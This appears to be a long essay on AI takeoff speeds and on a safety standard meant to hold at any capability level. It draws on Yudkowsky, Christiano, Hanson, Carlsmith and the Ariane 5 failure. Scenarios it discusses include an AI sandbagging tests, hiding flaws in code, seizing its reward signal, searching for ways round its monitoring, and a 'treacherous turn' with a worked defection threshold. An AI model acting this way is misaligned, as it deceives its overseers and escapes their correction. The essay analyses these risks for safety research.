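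Some more ordinary thresholds have nothing to do with self-improvement. Suppose an agent has a job with 100 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. If the agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, it finishes the job about once in 170 attempts. At 99 per cent it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and at 99.9 per cent it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Someone who tracked accuracy per step would think that progress had nearly stopped, even though the agent had gone from almost always failing the job to usually finishing it.

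An AI's incentives can also change sharply at a threshold of capability. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) is the transcript of an online discussion of an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In it, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that could hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything would not have that reason to hold back, yet the operators' records of the weaker one would show only good behaviour.

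Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* catalogues abilities of advanced agents, such as choosing actions by their expected consequences, and tries to match each to the safety problems it brings. It warns that developers may need to have solved a problem by the time an AI first acquires the ability that causes it. This is hard to plan for if they don't know when that will happen.

### Resources waiting to be used

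Capability can also rise suddenly because a small advance lets people use something they already had. AI researchers call the unused resource an overhang.

The clearest example is computing power. Suppose a company runs a research agent on 1 per cent of its chips because the agent isn't good enough to justify using more. A modest improvement then makes it worth running on all of them, so the company can run a hundred times as many copies without adding any chips. Research would not go a hundred times faster, because the copies would still compete for the compute needed to run experiments, but a forecast based on the size of the improvement would be too low.

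Yudkowsky compares an AI that has to wait for new chip factories before it can improve again to a nuclear pile that depends on delayed neutrons. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on existing servers, because it can reinvest its gains almost at once. In his 2013 scenario, by the time these easy gains run out, the AI is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular factories and then faster processors.

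Every step in that story is open to dispute, and the last few are very speculative. The order of the steps is more persuasive, because improvements that don't require building anything come first and may make the slower ones easier. In the 2021 discussion, he describes a milder version in which developers see an exciting result and give the next system ten times as much computing time.

Better methods can have the same effect on hardware that people already own. Sorting a million names by comparing each one with every other takes about half a trillion comparisons. A standard sorting method needs about 20 million, or 25,000 times fewer. A program that uses the slow method for part of its work could improve greatly in an afternoon by switching to the faster one.

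But people found the fast ways to sort names long ago. When many people care about a problem, somebody has usually found gains this large already. Arguments from overhang generally have this weakness. If several rich companies are competing to use every chip and technique, few large resources should be unused. These arguments are stronger for problems that have only recently become important, and for resources that an AI could take without permission.

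### Strength in one domain

Overall capability is a kind of average, but safeguards usually depend on particular abilities. Suppose a company tracks its models' average score on ten tests. A new model scores 90 on the test of finding software flaws, up from 20, and the same as before on the other nine. The average rises by seven points. The company may well have forecast that rise, but its security team had been relying on the models being poor at finding flaws.

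Capability has jumped in single domains before, without producing a program that was good at everything. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing Go, broke the trend in Go performance even though, by Yudkowsky's account, it contained little new technology. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins, but AlphaFold 2 was the first version good enough to start replacing other ways of determining them.

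Ord gives a reason to expect today's models to develop unevenly. Much of their recent progress has come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's answers and training reinforces whatever led to the right ones. This works well for mathematics and programming. Where nobody has a clear way to rate an answer, performance may level off, and Ord is not sure that even unlimited computing power would help. A forecast that is about right on average could then be too high for diplomacy and too low for programming, the ability that most directly helps with building the next model.

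### When tests run out

A developer could avoid some of these surprises by measuring capability often and in detail, but tests are least informative at the top of their range.

A model that improves from 98 to 99 per cent on an exam gains one point, the same as a model that improves from 50 to 51. But the first model has also halved its errors, so it goes twice as long between mistakes. An exam can't distinguish between two models that both score 100 per cent, even if one barely managed it and the other could have passed a far harder exam.

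METR's published time horizons have a similar limit. As Ord notes, METR's tasks go up to 16 hours of work for a person, and METR has said that the current version can't be used for longer horizons. A model that could reliably do a week's work and one that could do a month's would both exceed what it can measure. METR can write longer tasks, but it also needs people to do them for comparison, and someone would have to spend a month on each month-long task.

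Lewis argues in *General capability* that there is "no good y-axis" for AI capability, because every available measure is only related to it. A small rise in a test score might reflect a large gain in capability or almost none. Elo ratings have a clear meaning in terms of the odds of winning, but they do not translate into anything else. If your chance of beating a classmate in a maths test goes from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent, each step is the same size on an Elo-like scale, but you have not gained two equal units of mathematical ability.

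Lewis compares the Epoch Capabilities Index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The sizes of the steps come from assumptions in the statistical model. If the index rose by the same number of points every year, that would be a good reason to expect a similar rise next year, but it would be only limited reassurance, because a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, might not be rising at a steady rate. Likewise, an alarming upward bend in the index would not necessarily mean that such abilities were accelerating.

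Tests can also understate what a model can do. A score depends on the instructions, scaffolding code and budget used, and someone else may get more out of the same model. Suppose testers give a model one attempt at each of 100 tasks, and each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success. It will solve about five. A user who runs it 50 times on each task, and can recognise a correct answer, will solve about 92. Even a properly run test like this one gives only a lower bound on the model's capability, which the testers' colleagues may mistake for an estimate.

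These errors are unintentional, but an AI could also score low on purpose. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI works out that there are humans around and that it needs to hide its abilities from them, so it does its serious thinking elsewhere. Testing such a system more often would only produce more low scores.

### Predicting the level and predicting the actions

Even if a developer somehow overcame all of this and knew exactly how capable the next system would be, they would still be uncertain about what it would do.

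Vingean uncertainty, the inability to predict exactly what a smarter agent will do, is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He never wrote the story he thought important, about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he once tried something similar, the editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates the problem with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. Its programmers were not that good at chess, so to build a superhuman player they had to give up being able to foresee its exact moves.

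They still knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of being less sure of a smarter agent's actions and more sure of their outcome.

The article makes this precise with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The spectator then has the same expectations about each player's next move, but expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

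The difference is clearest after a surprise. If Deep Blue makes a move that the spectator thought very unlikely, the spectator should conclude that the move is good and that Deep Blue's opponent is in more trouble than it seemed. If RandomBlue makes the same move, it has probably blundered. A perfect reasoner could work out where each sequence of moves would lead, so its beliefs about which moves will be played would determine its beliefs about who will win. The spectator can't do that, so knowing that Deep Blue chooses moves for their results gives the spectator information beyond how likely each move is.

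We can be unsure what an agent will do even when we know how capable it is. A grandmaster could know Deep Blue's exact rating and still be unable to say where it will move. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, however, it makes no difference how intelligent the opponent is, because everybody can learn the best moves. Arbital allows for such exceptions in very simple, closed domains.

Engineers who review code written by an AI system might know precisely how good a programmer the model is and still have no idea where it would hide a flaw. They could be fairly sure only that it would succeed if it tried to hide one. A better forecast of its capability would not give them a list of actions to guard against.

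Deep Blue's programmers had the advantage of knowing how it chose its moves, because they had written the criterion themselves. Arbital suggests that some of an agent's strategy may be recognisable even without that knowledge. Explorers who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables were there to move electricity efficiently, even if they didn't know what the electricity was for.

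### Hanson's case for gradual progress

These mechanisms show how a forecast could be too low, but many forecasts have been too high. In the 1960s Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built before the end of the century. Lambert remembers when people expected AutoML to transform his field. Robin Hanson used an older example against Yudkowsky in a long argument on their shared blog in 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI that very quickly improves itself.

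Hanson imagines a company called UberTool that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to improve other tools, but the resulting bursts of progress usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such bursts in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

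The nearest thing to a real UberTool, he says, was the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. He was right about computers and about many of the details. In 1968 his team demonstrated tools including the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email in San Francisco. But these tools did not make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

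Hanson doubts that it would have made much difference if Engelbart had travelled forward in time to see modern tools. An effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use it. If that was true for Engelbart's team, he asks, why should a small team of AIs, or a single AI, be able to race ahead of everyone else?

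He takes the same view of intelligence. In an interview summarised by AI Impacts, he says the key is having many tools, none of them fully general. Organisms and industrial economies improve through lots of little things, and he expects intelligence to resemble them, even though academics like to reduce things to a simple essence.

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that the loop was too slow and too weak, since the mouse did not make Engelbart any cleverer. Hanson had listed factors that let one competitor pull far ahead of the rest, such as designs that depend on a few crucial choices. He thought that leaks of information and shared standards work against this, and explain why farming and industry spread more evenly than earlier innovations. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round. Hanson answered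 that he didn't see why AIs should have more of this cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

The language models built since then partly support both views. The Transformer is a fairly simple idea that has worked on a very wide range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's picture. But each new model has required a great many small improvements and much more computing power, as Hanson's view would suggest.

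In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still puts the chance that an AI grows explosively in secret, changes its goals and takes over at much less than one per cent. He argues that technologies rarely advance in big sudden jumps, rarely improve abilities across the board and, if powerful, rarely stay secret inside one project for long, so a technology that does all three should be rarer still. He also thinks owners who test and monitor a very profitable AI would be unlikely to miss such a change.

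If each of the rare properties had a one-in-ten chance, the chance of all of them together would be one in a thousand if they were independent, but they may not be. An AI that was good at improving AI might for that reason advance both suddenly and broadly, and its owners would have an obvious motive to keep it secret. Hanson's argument also concerns one particular disaster. His picture of many specialised tools improving at different rates is compatible with a model turning out to be far better at one thing than anybody planned for.

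Extrapolating from earlier changes in the pace of economic growth, Hanson expects the shift to an economy dominated by AI to take about a decade, which he considers plenty of time for ordinary testing to catch problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* objects that his table of past changes may show a trend, but it is unclear what justifies extending it. The table contains very few transitions. Hanson himself also thinks another shift to even faster growth might follow within a year or two.

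### Christiano's case, and growth that outruns a forecast

Christiano took over the defence of gradual progress in 2018 with an essay called *Takeoff Speeds*. His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build one that is slightly worse. That AI would already transform the world before the incredibly intelligent one arrived. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He rejects the view that growth will jump from 3 per cent a year to 3,000 per cent without first passing through 30 per cent.

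Yudkowsky accepts that there will be a slightly worse AI before a powerful one, but denies that it must have nearly the same effects. An hour before the first critical reactor, there was an almost critical one that was useless as a source of power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but none that flew 80 per cent slower. He asks where to find an earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's value. Chimpanzees, which he thinks have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's technology, do not get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

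Christiano anticipated the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He argues that evolution was not selecting for skill with technology, and that a process can steadily improve the traits it selects for while other traits change suddenly. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so he thinks usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky grants that the curve might look different but does not see why it should be smooth. He thinks the human case proves that a fairly small change to a brain can open up a huge range of abilities, and that developers could stumble on something similar.

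He also thinks the economy is a poor warning system. In 2021 he pointed out that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining delay was bureaucratic. AI could therefore become much more capable without much effect on economic output. He thought it most likely that the world economy would keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until everybody died very suddenly.

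Neither Yudkowsky nor Christiano has an equation that fits the evidence and rules out the other's view. Christiano's argument seems stronger for abilities that many companies are trying to improve and can easily measure, because a rival will usually have a slightly worse version. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is aiming at or testing for. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

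Even his gradual scenario is fast by ordinary standards. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, roughly six times the 3 per cent he starts from. If the next doubling took only a year, governments and companies would have had about four years of unmistakable warning, and everything they were trying to regulate would have been changing during that time.

Progress may look less gradual to the people responsible for safety than it does on a graph. Ord warns that recursive self-improvement could produce larger jumps in capability between released models. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the harm done by models of intermediate power, even if those models had existed for a few weeks inside a company.

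Capability can also exceed expectations when it grows smoothly, if the forecast growth rate is too low. Suppose a company expects its models' capability to double every year. It designs safeguards that will hold up to four times the present level, and schedules a review in two years, when it expects to reach that level. But capability doubles every eight months, with no jump, threshold or acceleration, and the models are not especially good at any one thing. They reach the limit after 16 months, and by the time of the review they are at twice the level the safeguards were built for.

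## What it means for an agent to be safe at any capability level

A design has advanced safety if it works, or fails without catastrophe, when the agent becomes much smarter than its developers. Meeting this standard doesn't depend on forecasting how capable the agent will become, whereas choosing a safety margin does. Suppose a company builds safeguards for four times its models' present capability, then finds that the models have reached eight times. It could choose a bigger margin next time, but that forecast could be wrong for the same reason.

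"Much smarter" covers several different changes. The design has to survive if the agent:

- knows more than its developers, or judges probabilities better than they do
- learns facts that they do not know
- searches more strategies than they could consider
- meets obstacles that nobody foresaw in detail
- gains power quickly
- has more cognitive power than it had in any test
- uses strategies that would make no sense to its developers even if someone described them in advance.

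These changes defeat different safeguards. A list of forbidden actions may fail against an agent that searches more strategies, because the list contains only what its writers thought of. A person with a pause button may be too slow if the agent gains power quickly. Human review fails when the agent's strategies make no sense to people. A medieval doctor who was told that mould would cure his patient could not have distinguished that advice from nonsense.

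### One design for every level

Many claims about safety have a limit in them, even if nobody states it. Here is such a claim beside the one that advanced safety requires, with L standing for some level of capability:

- The agent is harmless at every level up to L.
- The agent is harmless, or fails safely, at every level.

Developers could test an agent thoroughly and correctly conclude that it is harmless up to capability level L, but they also need to know that it will stay at or below L. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident, for each new model, that it will not exceed L. If their errors are independent, the chance that five models in a row stay within the limit is about 59 per cent.

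The claim that a single design is safe at every capability level is much stronger than the claim that each level has some design that is safe at that level. Engineers who strengthen their safeguards with each release rely on the weaker claim, which may be enough if they can always redesign before capability rises again. They might not be able to do so with an agent that rewrites itself. In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano says researchers should not be satisfied with techniques that need continuous innovation to keep pace with AI.

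Arbital's *AI safety mindset* compares this to the difference between building a bridge and securing a computer. A bridge engineer needs a design that stands up, while a security engineer needs one that withstands every attack, and a hundred failed attacks do not prove that the next will fail. Security is therefore harder to achieve and harder to confirm.

Christiano points out that AI does not progress along a single scale of capability, so "every level" has to mean every combination of abilities. In *Robustness to scale*, the AI safety researcher Garrabrant gives the example of a system in which one part suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If only the first part improves, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. In a discussion on Arbital, Christiano doubted that such a large gap in ability would develop unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that the system should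 be able to detect the gap and hold back the stronger part, or stop.

### The omnipotence test

The omnipotence test is the most extreme form of the requirement. Suppose the agent suddenly knew everything and could bring about any outcome. If it would then do catastrophic harm, Yudkowsky counts this as a fault in the design, however unlikely the agent is to get such power.

Yudkowsky compares an unsafe agent to a rocket with faulty software. Suppose NASA discovers that the software will crash, and the engines will explode, if four planets line up in a certain way. Even if no such alignment is due for a hundred years, the engineers would conclude that the program has a major bug. Correct software doesn't blow up the rocket under any arrangement of the planets, so the rare case shows that the code handles some more general case wrongly. Likewise, if an agent would do terrible things with unlimited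 power, its developers have given it the wrong objective, and its weakness has merely hidden this. On Arbital, Yudkowsky advises against using guesses about what an agent can't find out or do as "load-bearing premises" of its safety.

A real rocket failed in much this way. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to software from the earlier Ariane 4. The computer that tracked the rocket's movements tried to convert a number related to its horizontal velocity into another format, and the number was too large. The calculation that used this number served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had identified seven variables that might cause such an error, but they protected only four, partly to limit the computer's workload. They thought the other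 three were either physically limited or well within a safe margin. On Ariane 4, this was true of the variable that later caused the failure, but Ariane 5 accelerated faster, so the value went beyond the limit.

The engineers' assumption therefore held for Ariane 4 but not for its more powerful successor, Ariane 5. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no justification for it in the source code, and said the amount of documentation had in effect hidden the assumption from outside reviewers.

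The comparison with rockets may be too mild, because a rocket doesn't seek out the conditions that make it fail. An agent that fails the omnipotence test prefers some unacceptable outcome to every acceptable one, so it may look for a way to bring that outcome about. The Ariane engineers also knew how to protect a variable, but nobody knows how to do the equivalent for an agent's objective, so calling the failure a bug does not mean that anyone can fix it.

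Fixing every rare fault also takes time and money. Arbital concedes that the makers of an ordinary word processor might sensibly wait for a customer to complain. The stricter practice is for systems like space probes and reactor controls, where waiting for a failure to reveal a fault is unacceptable.

### Failing safely

An agent with perfect values would use any amount of power well. Advanced safety requires much less. An agent also meets the standard if it stops and waits for instructions when a situation is beyond its abilities, even if it has no idea what an ideal future would look like.

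The philosopher Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, distinguishes two kinds of AI using Yudkowsky's terms. A "sovereign" AI has values so good that people could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but follows instructions and does not go rogue. Carlsmith accepts that if an AI pursued a slightly wrong long-term goal with extreme force, the result could be worthless to humans. But he thinks developers should build AI that rejects opportunities to go rogue, which leaves more room for error in its other motivations. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that all he wants from a powerful and useful AI is that it not kill literally everyone, though he thinks even this is beyond present methods.

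If failing safely were the only requirement, a brick would pass. The design also has to work at some useful level of capability.

Stopping is not always safe. Ariane 5's engineers had specified that the computer should shut down if it detected any error. That made sense for a random hardware fault, since an identical backup could take over. But the backup was running the same software, so the same error shut down both computers. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that they could have kept sending their best estimates of which way the rocket was pointing. An agent that is landing an aircraft or running a power grid can also do great harm by switching itself off. Its developers have to work out beforehand how it can fail safely in that job, and make sure it can still recognise when it needs to fail that way.

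### Unusual inputs, containment, thresholds and incapacity

Engineers often call a system robust if it copes with unusual inputs. For example, a self-driving car should recognise a stop sign covered in snow. Advanced safety also concerns cases where the system itself has changed. A programmer might make the same request as last year, but the agent is now clever enough to see another way of fulfilling it. Even if the developers had tested last year's agent on a million more requests, they would still not know what the new one will do.

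Containment restricts what an agent can do, whereas advanced safety concerns what it would do if it could do more. Arbital's *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* illustrates the difference with an AI that unexpectedly gets Internet access. If its developers have directed it well, it aims to do good and knows enough to use the Internet for that. If they have limited it, it leaves the connection alone because they have not approved its use. If they have only opposed it, for example by disconnecting its computers and putting them in a cage that blocks radio signals, it would misuse the connection, so they were safe only while it had none. An agent can pass the omnipotence test if its developers rely on direction or limitation, but not if they rely on opposition.

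A company might promise to add safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a test of dangerous abilities. This rule applies to the company and doesn't change the agent's disposition. It can work well if the test detects the ability in time and the safeguards are ready and strong enough for whatever abilities lie beyond the threshold. Each of these conditions depends on an estimate of capability. An agent that paused whenever it gained an ability its operators had not approved would be different, because the response would be part of the agent's design.

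A program that leaves a bank account alone only because it can't get past the password is safe through incapacity, which is easy to confuse with limitation. Incapacity may be good enough for a program that never changes, but it is a poor reason to trust a system designed to become more capable.

### Not searching for a way round the safeguards

Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that an AI should be designed so that it and its human operators never come into conflict. Developers should not create a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it. Under this principle, an agent that searches for a way to disable its own monitoring is a design failure, even if it never finds one and does no harm.

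The argument is partly that the search wastes computer time the developers are paying for. More importantly, the developers would have to be sure the search will fail, but they can block only the strategies they think of, and the agent may think of others.

Arbital's account of the safety mindset describes an imaginary security system that shows how hard this is even against people. A program performs a dangerous action if it receives the right 20-character password. Its builder has proved mathematically that it will only answer "Yep" or "Nope" and will never accept a wrong password. He has also put the machine in a fortress. His proof is correct, but he did not consider how long the program takes to answer. It checks the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess that starts correctly. If the password contains only lower-case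 letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, far too many to try. An attacker who timed the answers could instead find each letter in at most 26 guesses, or 520 in all, repeating each guess often enough to average out random delays.

An agent can satisfy the principle without wanting its safeguards. In *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, Yudkowsky thinks it is more practical to aim for an agent that has no incentive to interfere with them. An agent that was enthusiastic about its off-switch might decide to improve the switch, or to shut itself down "extra hard". But he makes an exception for safeguards inside the agent's own code, because an agent that rewrites itself and is merely indifferent to a piece of safety code will probably leave that code out of the next version as useless.

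It is not clear how to build an agent that meets the principle. Arbital calls this a major open problem, because a clever enough general search for ways to achieve almost any goal will include a search for ways to avoid being switched off, since the agent can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Developers should still use locks, monitors and disconnected computers. Nuclear power stations are meant to prevent meltdowns, but they also have a concrete shell around the reactor in case one happens. Arbital recommends working in the same order. Developers would first assume that every external safeguard will fail, and design an agent that would remain harmless anyway. They would then assume that this design has failed, and add whatever external safeguards might prevent a catastrophe. At this second stage, estimates of the agent's real abilities help developers decide how strong the safeguards should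 be.

If an agent's design and its external safeguards each had a one-in-twenty chance of failing independently, both would fail only once in 400 times. But a jump in capability could make them fail together, by exposing a flaw in the agent's objective and giving the agent the means to get past the safeguards. The safeguards are still worth having, but they add less protection than the multiplication suggests. If an agent does try to escape and the safeguards hold, its developers should treat the attempt as proof that they were wrong about the design, rather than count it as a success for the safeguards.

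### Three cases

A program that chooses Go moves by searching through board positions would play far better with a billion times more computing power, but it would still only put stones on the board. Its objective ranks only board positions, and it has no model of the opponent, the room or the computer it runs on. Connecting it to the Internet would not change this.

The omnipotence test therefore has no clear meaning for this program, and Arbital applies the test only to agents meant to act in the real world. The program is safe because of what it searches over, and no amount of computing power changes that. But suppose its developers replaced it with an agent that could send any message over the Internet and got a reward for each win. With a stronger search, that agent might discover that threatening an opponent works better than playing a clever opening.

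**An agent held back only by ignorance.** The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, a theoretical agent that would need unlimited computing power. It chooses actions to maximise a reward number, which Hutter imagined its creators would control and use to train it. His student Nick Hay, who had worked with Yudkowsky and others, pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by taking control of the reward number and making sure nobody could ever take it back.

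Suppose a practical version of AIXI did not know that it could do this. It would do what its creators wanted, perhaps for years, because that was the best way it knew to get a reward. If it then learned one fact about its own wiring, it would have a reason to turn against them, even though its objective had not changed. This agent fails the test. Hiding the wiring diagram would not help it pass, because its safety would then depend on the agent never finding the diagram.

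Garrabrant describes a system that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. If its predictions were perfect, it would do nothing that those people would reject. But a weaker version would make mistakes, and if it built one prediction on another, they could add up until it pursued something that nobody wants. If each prediction has a 97 per cent chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of 20 has only about a 54 per cent chance of containing no mistakes.

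An agent might pass the omnipotence test and still be dangerous. The test assumes unlimited power and perfect knowledge, and perfect knowledge removes the errors that could cause harm. Advanced safety has to hold at every capability level, but the test examines only the highest. It would be better to vary power and knowledge separately. A very powerful agent is more worrying when its knowledge of its operators' wishes is ordinary rather than perfect. To be safe, it would have to notice its own uncertainty and ask before doing anything serious.

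Garrabrant calls this robustness to scaling down. A commenter on his essay was less concerned, because developers can check whether a system is already well above the level at which it would fail. That reply is fair when the mistakes are visible, but less convincing when the system has to predict what people would think of something no one has ever done.

### Whether omniscience makes sense

No physical agent could know everything. Its memory is part of the world, so that memory would have to hold a complete description of itself as well as of everything else. If the agent also knew in advance what it was going to do, it is unclear in what sense it would still be choosing. Omnipotence has similar problems, because two agents with different objectives could not both be able to bring about any outcome, and a company may run thousands of agents at once.

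Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to demand that an AI pass the omnipotence test, which asks whether it would choose well with arbitrary amounts of power, even if someone could make that test precise. He distinguishes an AI that is like a prisoner who would kill you at the first good opportunity from one that is more like a decent personal assistant, who might turn on an employer only in some far-fetched dilemma. Both could fail the test, but most people would surely rather work with the assistant, so a pass-or-fail result misses an important difference between them.

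Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, adds that an AI needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will face. You can be confident that your best friend won't kill you, even though he has never had a safe chance to and you haven't considered how he would behave as ruler of the universe. But Carlsmith also notes that a more capable AI has dangerous options in more situations. To know which dangerous situations an AI will face, its developers would need to know how capable it will become.

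The test is easier to defend as a way of finding faults. Christiano's essay uses extreme cases this way, considering systems that maximise their reward perfectly without predicting that they will exist. When he wrote it, he guessed that AI would probably turn out fine without any special work on control. He compares himself to someone designing safety features for a car that does not exist yet. Saying that the finished car will obviously have all reasonable safety features would not help that person, whose job is to think of them.

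This use of the test does not require a coherent idea of omniscience. Developers can list the things that their agent must not know or be able to do, and then suppose, one at a time, that it knows or can do them. For a company whose engineers review code written by an AI, the list might include knowing which changes are part of a test, or being able to leave messages for later versions of the AI. If the agent would then do something terrible, the developers have found an assumption that their safety depends on. If they decide they can't remove it, they can at least write it down where a reviewer will see it. The Ariane engineers could have asked what would happen if one of their three unprotected numbers got too big, without having to imagine an infinitely fast rocket.

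## Whether unforeseen capability justifies that standard

Writing down an assumption is much easier than designing an agent that doesn't need it. Developers may misjudge how capable their agent will become, but that alone doesn't justify requiring a design that works at any level of capability. Engineers, for example, build sea walls of a fixed height without knowing how high the worst wave of the next century will be. This is reasonable because they have records of earlier storms, where the waves strike doesn't depend on where the wall is low, and the town can usually rebuild after a flood. If all three conditions held for AI, a generous safety margin would be enough.

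### Tests on a weaker agent

Suppose a company picks 3,000 tasks at random from the work its agent will do, and the agent does nothing harmful in any of them. If it did harm in one task in a thousand on average, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without harm. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is lower.

That reasoning is like drawing balls from a barrel. A large enough sample reveals a lot about the balls still inside but guarantees nothing about a different barrel. Likewise, the calculation assumes that the same agent will keep doing the same mix of tasks, so its result may not hold for a more capable agent or for the same agent with new options.

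An agent's earlier behaviour may still be informative after its abilities or options change. Trials on mice tell doctors something about people, but how much depends on biology, and testing ten times as many mice would not settle it. A sceptic needs specific reasons to expect a context change, meaning a shift in an agent's abilities or options after which earlier good behaviour no longer predicts good behaviour. The mere possibility of such a change is not enough, just as nobody closes a bridge that held on Monday because it might collapse on Tuesday for some unknown reason.

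One reason is that new options can make a flawed objective harmful. In an example of Yudkowsky's, an agent's objective is to produce smiles. While it is weak, the best method it can find is to make people happy, and its developers are delighted. Later it becomes able to build molecular machines, and finds that it can produce far more smiles by covering the planet with microscopic smiley faces. Let U be the agent's objective and V what its developers want, with V = 0 if they never run the agent at all. If π₁ is the best plan the agent can find during development and π₂ the best it can find later, then

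U(π₂) > U(π₁), but V(π₁) > 0 > V(π₂)

By its own objective the agent has simply improved.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. How much harm this does depends on the errors in the measure. Suppose each plan has a true value and a measurement error, both drawn independently from the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the best-scoring of ten plans gets an average score of about 2.2, half of it real value and half error. If it picks from a million plans, the average score rises to about 6.9, and half of that is still real value. A stronger search therefore finds better plans on average, even though the score overstates their value by more.

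Loopholes are different, because an agent that considers more plans is more likely to find one. Suppose one plan in a million is a disaster that scores better than any honest plan. An agent that considers a thousand plans will find such a plan in about one attempt in a thousand, so most tests will miss it. With the same objective and the same proportion of bad plans, an agent that considers ten million plans will fail to find one in only about one attempt in 22,000.

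Developers can patch the loopholes they find, but the faults may then reappear in forms that nobody blocked. If the agent proposes a drug that makes people grin and its developers forbid drugs, it may then propose electrodes in the facial muscles. Suppose the objective has 500 loopholes and the agent can at first find only 20. Once its developers have patched those 20, the agent will pass every test, but a successor that can find 300 will have 280 left to use. Passing the tests shows that the developers patched the loopholes they saw, and the number of patches they needed is a reason to expect more faults.

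In these cases the agent isn't hiding anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described another possibility, the treacherous turn, in which an agent behaves well only while its operators can still correct it. Suppose an agent values its present arrangement at 60, complete success in its objective at 100, and retraining at 0. If it moves against its operators with probability p of succeeding, its expected value is 100p, so it cooperates as long as p is below 0.6. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of success and one with a 59 per cent chance will have the same spotless record, but a small gain in capability would turn the second against its operators. Bostrom adds that an agent might welcome its own destruction if it expects the engineers to build another with much the same objective. An agent might also cooperate sincerely for years and then discover a treacherous plan it had never considered.

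Self-improvement can also make safeguards outdated. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that practises a task and resets itself between attempts. An update to its controller may take it beyond the assumptions behind its safety guard, and a revised reset routine may no longer return it to a safe starting position. If the robot also revises how it learns, it can change what the safeguards need to cover. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that changes to the improvement process can invalidate earlier checks.

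### The risk over ten generations

Even if these problems arise only above some capability level, and each new system will very probably stay below it, the risk of exceeding it accumulates with each round of self-improvement. If developers are 95 per cent confident that each generation will stay below that level, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of ten generations will exceed it is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.95¹⁰). By the fourteenth generation, the chance is more than half. To keep the total risk over ten generations down to 5 per cent, developers would need to be about 99.5 per cent confident each time.

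At three weeks per generation, they would reach the tenth in about seven months.

The errors probably aren't independent. If every forecast rests on the same mistaken belief, they may all be right or wrong together, and the total risk could be as low as 5 per cent. If at most one forecast in the series could ever fail, the total would be 50 per cent. The confidence figure could also change between rounds. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) points out that selection and inheritance can sustain or amplify a risk across rounds, so a flaw that helps a system score well may become more common. Developers who learn from a near miss could reduce the risk.

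An excess also need not be catastrophic. If only one excess in ten does irreparable damage, the risk of such damage is 0.5 per cent per generation and about 5 per cent over ten generations. Most people would not board an aircraft with those odds, but the figures depend heavily on the one-in-ten assumption. A modest risk in each generation can add up to a large one. This does not prove that an agent must be safe at every level of intelligence, since developers might reduce the risk through better testing.

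### Danaher's objection

Critics of Bostrom proposed better testing. They would keep an AI in a closed environment that simulates the real world, test it repeatedly, and release it only when it seemed safe. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar Danaher examines this objection and Bostrom's reply that a dangerous AI would also behave well in the tests.

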